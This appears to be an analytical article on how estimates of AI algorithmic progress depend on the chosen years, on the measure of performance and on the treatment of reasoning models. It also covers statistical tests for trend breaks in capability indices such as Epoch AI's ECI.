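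The *Origin* paper makes a similar calculation for transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. Their efficiency stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which use the whole network each time, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. This assumes that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute, reaching 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If these studies are right, the growth rate against ordinary transformers would be above zero, though it would still depend on the baseline.

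#### What the reconstruction implies for each start year

The latest version of the *Origin* paper accounts for a total gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, at the compute of large 2023 training runs. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352×. Another 3.7× comes from a change in how developers divided compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 study led them to build models too large for their data, and a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected this. All other innovations together contribute 2.6×. The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

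These components can be used to calculate the rate for different start years. The rows for 2016 and 2020 count only the large gains within the window, so they are minimum estimates.

| Window | Gains included | Total | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 | All | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| 2016–2023 | Transformer and Chinchilla correction | 1,309× | 2.8× |
| 2017–2023, measured against an early transformer | Chinchilla correction and smaller innovations | 9.5× | 1.5× |
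| 2020–2023 | Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 1.5× |

Moving the start from 2012 to 2016 raises the rate, because the window still includes the transformer but is four years shorter. The rate falls by almost half when the transformer becomes the baseline. The 2020 row rests on a single event, the correction of the 2020 advice. It assumes that developers had followed that advice, which the paper could not establish for many models. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from this correction at 1.75× to 4×, depending on model size.

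The reconstruction is uncertain. The experiments used far less compute than the training runs they are meant to explain, and Ho notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The paper's version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reported a total of 6,930×, more than twice the latest figure. Making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% larger or smaller, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the contrast between starting before and after the transformer is more reliable than any particular rate in the table.

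#### One total, several windows

When one event accounts for most of a gain, the choice of years over which to spread it is partly arbitrary. An earlier version of the *Origin* paper implied a total gain of 155× for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads this gain over 2017–2025 and gets 1.9× a year, a doubling time of about 13 months. Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the *Origin* paper, spreads it over 2012–2023 in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) and gets 1.58× a year, a doubling time of 18 months. Forethought says that almost all of the gain comes from the switch to transformers, and that the doubling time would be vastly longer without it.

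In their best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to having 22,000 times more compute. They started in 2014 because their earliest model with known compute was from that year. The *Origin* paper gives the same total for 2012–2023. Spreading it over eleven years instead of nine lowers the annual rate from 3.0× to 2.5×.

### Starting after the transformer

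Gundlach also compares start years directly, holding the size of the training run fixed. The *Origin* experiments imply a gain of 2.85× from 2019 to 2023, or 1.3× a year, compared with 1.58× a year for 2012–2023. He attributes the slower rate to the shorter window, which excludes early innovations such as the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure, a guess that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. That guess relies heavily on the *Origin* paper, so it isn't independent support.

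Gundlach's other source, the NanoGPT speedrun, gives a faster rate. Competitors try to train a small model like GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. The dataset is fixed, so the results exclude most gains from better data. Gundlach estimates that efficiency rose 1.61× a year over 2019–2026, which would be 6.77× over 2019–2023. He suggests that some of the speedrun's tricks may not work in larger models, and that his own experiments probably missed some innovations.

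The speedrun figure also depends on the start date. The competition began in 2024, but Gundlach counts from 2019 because the baseline resembles GPT-2. The total gain is roughly 30×, which would be more than 5× a year if the count started in 2024. Counting from 2019 is more reasonable because competitors could use several years of published research from the first day. However, this makes the 2019–2023 figure an average taken from the longer period, not a measurement of those four years.

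Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also start in 2019, but they vary the training data. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained different combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, better data increased efficiency 12.0× (1.5× a year) and better models increased it 3.7× (1.2× a year). The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year.

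Their rate for models alone is close to the 1.3× that Gundlach derives for 2019–2023. Both studies start when transformers were already in use, and both find that later changes to models brought modest savings at small scale.

The finding that data contributed more than models depends on starting in 2019. Patel and Han's 2019 recipe is GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Had they started with an LSTM, the transformer's gain would have counted as a model improvement. Ho and colleagues' estimate of that gain is relatively low, at 7.2×, but including it would still raise the contribution from models to about 27×, more than twice the 12.0× from data. Data also improved before 2019, so an earlier start would raise its contribution too, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment for those years.

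GPT-2 is an unusual baseline for data too, because its developers trained it with many passes through a small dataset. Gundlach argues that fewer passes through a larger dataset of the same quality would have made it much more efficient. He suspects that better text accounts for a gain of about 2–4× over the period, and that the rest of the apparent data progress comes from using data more sensibly.

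Patel and Han caution that their results may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that the main value of many model improvements was to make larger training runs possible. An experiment that fixes compute at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit, whichever starting year it uses.

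## Ending the series before or after reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI had trained them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and whatever led to good answers is strengthened. The models also worked through many intermediate steps before answering, which used more compute per question.

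Both changes raised test scores without a larger pretraining run. The main long-run studies ended too early to include them, and a series that tracks pretraining loss does not capture them, whatever year it ends.

### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan illustrates the problem by comparing the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces those figures. The last column of the table adds Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

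| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on AECI (149 versus 127). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats these numbers simply as capability scores, so readers could easily mistake them for Epoch AI's scores, which are 18 points apart. According to the reference page *Epoch AI* on Hugo Bowne's website, the two scales are not directly comparable because Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. For these four models, however, both scales give the same ranking and similar gaps.

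GPT-4.5 also has a much lower loss than o3. The difference of 0.026 is more than a typical year's improvement in OpenAI's base models between 2022 and early 2026, which Cotra and Denain put at 0.022. But o3 leads by roughly 10 points on both capability indices. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI.

The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. An analyst who tracked only loss over those years would have reported very slow progress, but loss fell much faster in 2026.

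### Moving only the last year

Epoch AI publishes the ECI score and release date of each record model, so it is easy to calculate how the choice of final year changes the estimated rate. Each row below shows the rise in ECI since GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 with a score of 126.2, divided by the time elapsed.

| Last model in the series | Release | ECI | Points per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
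| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 11.2 |

Moving the end of the series from June to December 2024 triples the estimated rate, and extending it another eighteen months raises the rate by only two points a year. The size of the first increase depends partly on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the rate would rise from 7.3 to 12.4 points a year.

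Leaving out reasoning models has a similar effect to ending early. Without them, the December 2024 series would end with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released six days before o1, and the rate would be 5.1 points a year instead of 9.3.

Epoch AI's fitted trends are 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning records run from March 2023 to February 2025, so the two trends cover different periods as well as different kinds of model. Non-reasoning records rose from 132.7 in late September 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 12 points a year. Five months is too short to establish a rate, but this rise suggests that the difference in periods explains some of the gap between 14 and 6.

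Ho and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison by extrapolating the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024. They chose this cutoff as the worst possible moment to make a forecast. Their forecast was slightly too low for the following year, when every record-setting model was a reasoning model.

The change also came at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. OpenAI's models held most of the records in between, so the industry trend largely followed OpenAI's. A window that ends in mid-2025 therefore ends after the change at OpenAI but before the change at Anthropic.

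These are rates of capability growth, and some of the growth came from more physical compute. The effect on an efficiency series depends on how much training compute reasoning methods save. The latest Epoch AI review of algorithmic progress, by Anson Ho, lists an estimated gain of roughly 10× for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. If that gain arrived all at once in September 2024, it would multiply the yearly rate fitted to September 2023–September 2025 by 5.6, according to the formula for a level jump. It would raise the rate fitted from the start of 2012 to the same end date by only 7%.

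### The cost of catching up, 2023–2025

The highest widely discussed rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. This catch-up rate can exceed the rate of progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match.

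Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several thresholds on the index, he fitted a line to the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. The median slope was a 16× reduction in compute a year. Weighting the slopes by how reliable he judged each threshold to be gave a mean of 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

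The individual thresholds cover very different lengths of time:

| Length of record | Thresholds on the index | Rates per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than two years | 5, 15, 20 | 16×, 11×, 9× |
| About a year | 10, 25 | 70×, 210× |
| Seven to nine months | 30, 35, 40, 45 | 17×, 26×, 17×, 30,000× |
| Under two months | 50, 55, 60 | 2×, 11×, 6× |

Estimates from the three long records agree fairly well, but those from the shorter records vary enormously. Every record that starts in 2023 begins with GPT-4, because weaker models from that period lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-4 scored 21.5, which makes it a sensible starting point for the threshold of 20 but far too strong for the threshold of 5. The estimate of 9× a year at the threshold of 20 is therefore probably the most trustworthy.

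Excluding the threshold of 45 would lower the headline weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. Grok 3 was the first model recorded at that threshold, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that the field did not make an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week.

#### The objection about Llama and Grok

A reader objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The reader expected that removing the two models would bring the results close to earlier estimates.

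When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. He also recalculated each threshold after dropping one record model at a time, and found that Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model at the only threshold where it held a record. The reader accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still preferred the median because the weighted mean had fallen so much after what was effectively the removal of one model, Grok 3.

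The reader also objected that the method was unreliable, even if its median looked reasonable, because individual thresholds gave anything from 1.2× to more than 10^16× a year, depending on which compute estimates Scher accepted. Scher agreed that no exact figure deserved confidence, but argued that the results were still high enough to rule out 3× as an estimate of catch-up. The reader agreed that 3× was too low.

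They also disagreed about whether reasoning training should count. The reader listed it among the reasons the estimate was too high, along with developers tuning newer models to the benchmarks. Scher replied that it was algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. However, Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort, and the training total leaves out the compute spent on answers. In one of his examples, a small Qwen model matched or beat a larger one from 7.5 months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40× a year. The small model cost more to run because it wrote many more words per answer.

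Their forecasts ended up close. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and the reader expected it to fall about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate of the catch-up rate is also 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### How the choice of Llama models changes the rate

Ho and colleagues (2025) used much the same years as Scher but separated compute from algorithms with an equation:

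C = k·log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is its algorithmic quality, and k is the capability gained per log point of compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes trained with the same methods and data. They had enough such models in only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168 and Δb at the capability frontier was 0.297, so the central estimate is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The table gives the rates when k comes from one family at a time, with 95% intervals in brackets.

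| Family used to estimate k | k | Rate among the most capable models | Rate among models with the highest algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

This choice of family accounts for most of the 3–40× range around the central estimate of 9× for the highest-quality models. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the improvement, which makes Δb larger, and because the analyst divides Δb by k before taking the exponential.

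Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Averaging only the two older families would lower the estimate for the most capable models from 6× to about 4×. Four models therefore affect the estimate about as much as many of the changes to the range of years described earlier.

The same equation gives a rough idea of how much a loss series omits. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on this scale and o3 at its high setting has 2.51, but their pretraining losses differ by only 0.002. With the average k, the capability gap is equivalent to about 80 times more training compute. The figure is 40 times with Llama 2's k and nearly 500 times with Llama 3.1's.

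Two other methods in the paper gave higher central figures. A regression on all the models gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Fitting lines to the least compute at each capability level, as Scher did, gave about 10× a year, with individual results ranging from 2× to 400×. Ho and colleagues consider this last method unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher disagrees because this method uses more models than the main one, which estimates k from only twelve.

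### Late windows with lower rates

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models, with prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied the words and word fragments each model processed in a benchmark by the lowest available price, then fitted this equation:

log price = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. The data for graduate-level science questions contain 138 prices for 93 models.

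Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given result fell 5–10× a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to their running cost. They then divided by the decline in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year.

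This method includes the cost of reasoning models' long answers, so a model that doubles its score by writing ten times as much text is credited with much less progress than in Scher's analysis. It doesn't include the cost of training. The average also combines very different rates. Before the adjustments, the price fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

An earlier study found that prices fell between 10× and 1,000× a year. Gundlach and colleagues think the choice of years explains part of the gap between that range and their own estimate, since their data begin in April 2024 and miss any sharp falls when the technology was new. They also counted the longer answers of reasoning models and used nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

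Gundlach's estimate of 1.6× a year from the NanoGPT speedrun is the lowest in this group. It also covers the window that ends latest, 2019–2026. He calculates the annual rate by taking the seventh root of the total gain. If he counted both 2019 and 2026 as full years, he would take the eighth root and get 1.5×.

This estimate excludes gains from reasoning, even with a 2026 endpoint, because the speedrun's target is a pretraining loss. Gundlach calculates that better data and better use of it would raise the total gain from about 30× to about 300× and the rate to 2.2×. The extra factor of ten comes from comparing GPT-2's original training with 2024 replications, so it excludes any later improvement in data.

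### Three changes at once

Estimates that end after 2023 usually differ from those that end in 2023 in the years they cover, the measure of performance they use, and their treatment of post-training. The next table lists all three for the estimates above.

| Source | Years | What stays fixed | Treatment of post-training | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Score on ten benchmarks | Gains included, compute left out | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (80%, overall view) |
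| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | About 2023–2025 | Capability from 38 benchmarks | Gains included, compute mostly left out | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), highest algorithmic quality | About 2023–2025 | Capability from 38 benchmarks | Gains included, compute mostly left out | 9× | 3–40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Score on one benchmark at a time | Gains included, cost of answers counted, training cost left out | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%, science questions) |
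| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Pretraining loss | Gains and compute both left out | 1.6× | None given |

The 2012–2023 language-model study, which found a rate of about 3×, differs from MIRI's 16× estimate in three ways: it covers different years, holds pretraining loss fixed, and leaves out post-training.

Scher's median of 16× can be compared with the 10× that Ho and colleagues found by fitting similar lines, because both estimates cover nearly the same years and treat post-training in much the same way. They differ mainly in the capability index they use, and the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

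Scher also restricted his own data to models released from July 2024 onwards, changing nothing else. The median rose slightly, to 17×, and the weighted mean rose from 57× to 71×. This is weak evidence about reasoning models, because eight of his twelve usable thresholds already began in July 2024 or later, and both versions of the data end well after o1's release.

The two ECI series that end in June and December 2024 come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning models, because they use the same index and start with the same model. However, they measure capability, and nobody has published a pair of efficiency estimates that differ only in end date.

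No comparison isolates the effect of counting post-training compute, because developers rarely disclose it. Scher believes it was less than 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of his models, though not for Grok 4. If he is right, leaving it out hardly matters. The error could be much larger for newer models. If the last model in a one-year series used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the first used almost none, counting it would cut an estimate of 6× a year to 3×. Over two years, it would cut 6× a year to 4.2×.

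### Ho's review of the published rates

In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates, including their error bars, ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year. He thinks none of them fully captures improvements in post-training. There is little evidence on post-training alone. One collection of estimates puts the gains from individual techniques at 5× to 30×, and Anthropic has published an informal figure of 3× a year without giving its reasoning.

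Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, counting all training compute, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He does not know what the rate was before the recent growth in post-training and thinks it may have risen since. If it had been 10× throughout the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data and gains that grow with the size of the training run explain much of the difference, but isn't sure that they are enough.

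## Testing whether the trend has changed

Comparing the slopes before and after the first reasoning models assumes that the trend changed when they appeared. The comparison is even weaker if the analyst picks the date after seeing the data, because some date will always give the largest difference. Econometricians instead estimate the break date from the data, then test whether the break improves the fit by more than a search over many dates would by chance.

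### Estimating the date

The usual model for a trend break is two straight lines that meet at an unknown date s:

y(t) = a + g₁·t + (g₂ − g₁)·max(0, t − s)

Here y is the measure of progress, a is its starting level, and g₁ and g₂ are the slopes before and after the break. For each candidate break date s, the analyst fits a, g₁ and g₂ by least squares, which minimises the residual sum of squares (RSS), and then keeps the date with the smallest RSS. *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) describes this search as the common way to date a break in level or trend.

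An analyst can fit the two lines without requiring them to meet, which lets the model represent a jump in level as well as a change in slope. If the lines must meet, the fit may show a jump as a change in slope at some nearby date.

A series can also have more than one break. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) shows how to estimate and test for several breaks at unknown dates together. According to a review by Casini and Perron (2018), *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a test that allows for only one break can miss both when there are two, for instance if progress speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate.

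### Allowing for the search

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is the special case in which g₁ equals g₂. The size of the improvement can be measured with the likelihood-ratio statistic:

LR = n·ln(RSS of one line / RSS of two lines)

where n is the number of observations. If the analyst fixed the date in advance and the trend never changed, LR would exceed about 3.8 only 5% of the time. That threshold is too low for an analyst who tries many dates and reports the largest LR, since each date is another chance for noise to look like a break.

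In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) derived test thresholds that account for searching for the break date. Standard theory does not apply to such a search because the break date is a parameter only if there is a break. In the corrected table that Andrews published under the same title in 2003, the 5% threshold for a change in one coefficient is 3.79 for a single date and 9.11 for a search over the middle 80% of the sample. If there were no break, a test at a date fixed in advance would have about a 1 in 400 chance of giving a value of 9.11 or higher. Each additional break multiplies the number of combinations to search. For example, 5,000 candidate dates form about 12.5 million pairs.

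Even the higher thresholds can be too low. In the lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested about 200 quarterly observations of US economic growth. These thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of a break, but a simulation of the test on data without a break gave 0.106, which is not significant. Hansen concludes that the search test finds far too many breaks in small samples. The uncertainty about the break's date also depends on the method. Hansen's best estimate was the end of 1980, and one standard method gave a 90% interval of about three years around it, while another gave an interval of thirty years.

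### The latest change is the hardest to detect

A line fitted to the last two or three observations can match them almost perfectly, whatever the true trend. Analysts therefore don't search for breaks near either end of the sample, and Hansen recommends excluding 15% of the observations at each end. If observations are evenly spaced over four years, the search excludes breaks in the last seven months. Forecasters most need to know whether the trend changed in that period, but the test has little power to detect a change there.

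*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) developed a test for changes at the end of a sample that works even if only one observation follows the possible change. It compares how badly the model fits the latest observations with how badly it fits every earlier stretch of the same length. AI data contain few earlier stretches. With 17 records, there are only 14 pairs before the last two records, so a result significant at 5% requires the last pair to fit worse than all 14. McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in simulations that tests for breaks near the edges of a sample sometimes need large samples to have reasonable power.

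### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI applied the joined-lines method to its capabilities index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tested 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles and found the best break at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speedup of 1.85×.

To compare this model with a single line, Epoch AI used two criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

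AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

where p is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. A single line has two parameters, and two joined lines have four: a starting level, two slopes and a date. Both criteria preferred the break. The difference in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1, and the difference in BIC to 5.7 to 1.

These ratios count the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching for the best date gives the model more freedom to fit the data than one parameter would. Epoch AI's AIC values imply a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 9.2, just above Andrews's 5% threshold of 9.11 and well below the 1% threshold of 12.59. The comparison is rough because Andrews's table assumes a large sample and explanatory variables that do not trend over time, but it suggests that the evidence for a break in these 17 records was borderline.

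Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples of the records, with replacement, and refitted both models to each. The model with a break had the better AIC score in 90% of the samples and the better BIC score in about 80%, so the result does not depend on one or two records. However, this test does not measure how often a steady trend would produce a similar result, because every sample comes from data that already contain the apparent break.

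Ho and colleagues (2025) used simulated data to test how often a similar break search finds a false acceleration. They generated benchmark scores for models that improved at a constant rate, and counted an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set multiple. The search found a false acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. On their real data, it found a break in April 2024 with a speedup of 1.95×, just below the 2× they required.

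#### How large, and when

Epoch AI's 90% ranges for its estimates are wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85× | 1.3× to 3.1× |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The range of dates begins three days after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The series then has no new record until the end of February 2024, almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no other model has led the index for even a third as long as GPT-4.

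This flat stretch has a large effect on the estimated speedup. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. The acceleration does remain, but it becomes much larger. If the series starts with GPT-4 and the break stays at 8 April 2024, the same scores give slopes of 2.7 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it, a sixfold speedup. The four records from before GPT-4 show rapid progress, so including them makes the slope before the break much steeper.

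Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the range of dates for the break ends more than three weeks before the first of them came out. Part of this mismatch may arise because the model requires the two trend lines to meet at the break. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster rate, a line through their scores would meet the earlier trend line at a date before the jump. Epoch AI's similar analysis of METR's time horizon put the break in October 2024, after the first reasoning models came out, and found a smaller acceleration of 40%.

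#### A sudden break or a gradual acceleration

Epoch AI acknowledged comparing the break only with a straight line, and left smooth exponential growth for future work. As a simple check on how much this omission matters, the next table adds a quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily, fitted to the same 17 scores. The last column extends each curve to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record.

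| Model | AIC | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 |

In Epoch AI's later data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The straight line's forecast is off by more than five points, while both accelerating models are within one point. This is better evidence of acceleration than the original fit, because none of the three models was fitted to the 2026 score. It does little to show that the change was sudden, because the quadratic's forecast was almost as accurate as the break's and AIC favours the break by only about 3.4 to 1. In the quadratic model, the slope was already rising in 2022, with no sudden change in April 2024.

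### Testing curves by their forecasts

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) returned to the question with more data and a different test, comparing eight curves by how well each predicted scores that had not yet been used to fit it. In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula or rule | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
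| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new rate are both possible |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that change slope at an estimated date | At most one break, if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Accelerates slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Accelerates at a rate set by p |
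| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Slope grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at the date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, extended back to March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; a combination of results from several mathematics benchmarks; and results from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing working machine-learning code for unusual problems.

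The researchers also prepared each dataset in four ways. The first was the usual frontier series, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the frontier into a daily series, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version addresses a bias that arises when companies release models more often, which adds points to a frontier series and can make progress look faster when it isn't.

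#### Expanding-window validation

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on their forecasts, using an expanding window. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until they had used all the data. They scored forecasts of the next observation and of everything within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance, so they could not later pick one that favoured a particular curve.

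Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single trend line from 2023 onwards. Separating reasoning models from non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across those three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

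The reasoning split has an advantage over the April 2024 analysis because it sorts models by type, so it doesn't require searching for a date. But the choice of split still relies partly on hindsight. By 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had been important, while an analyst in 2024 would have had many other plausible ways to divide the models.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single line fit it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of task, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A real break could also easily have gone undetected, because the WeirdML series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

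The three measures that show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

#### Why no growth curve won

To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. For the daily series, it instead dropped a continuous block covering a tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined it in a set of best-performing curves. With 20 or fewer observations, each trial is at least 5% of the total, so a single influential model is enough to add a curve to the set. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

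Several accelerating curves did well enough that Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Such curves can be almost identical over the few years with data and then diverge rapidly. There are also few independent forecasts to judge them by. The ECI test began in June 2024 and Epoch AI published the results in April 2026, so there was time for only three full six-month periods without overlap. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that these measures accelerated but have little basis for choosing between a faster straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper.

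### From capability to algorithms

All these tests look for changes in the trend in capability, which also rises when developers use more compute. As with the time horizon, the slope of a capability index is the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by a constant, here k. A break in that slope therefore implies a break in algorithmic progress only if k and the growth rate of training compute stayed the same.

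Ho and colleagues (2025) found a break at which capability growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Under this assumption, with compute growing 5× a year throughout and their average k of 0.168, algorithmic progress would have risen from 1.6× to 12× a year. With their k of 0.22 from all models with known compute, it would have risen from almost nothing to 4.6× a year. A doubling in capability growth can therefore correspond to a much larger change in algorithmic progress, and the size of that change is very uncertain.

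Compute could explain the whole break only if its growth had risen from 5× a year to 37× with the lower k, or to 23× with the higher one. Estimates for individual models show much slower growth. Epoch AI puts GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25. Training compute therefore grew about 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 1.6× a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or 2.6× using the top of the range for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5, an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 was still only 3.9× a year.

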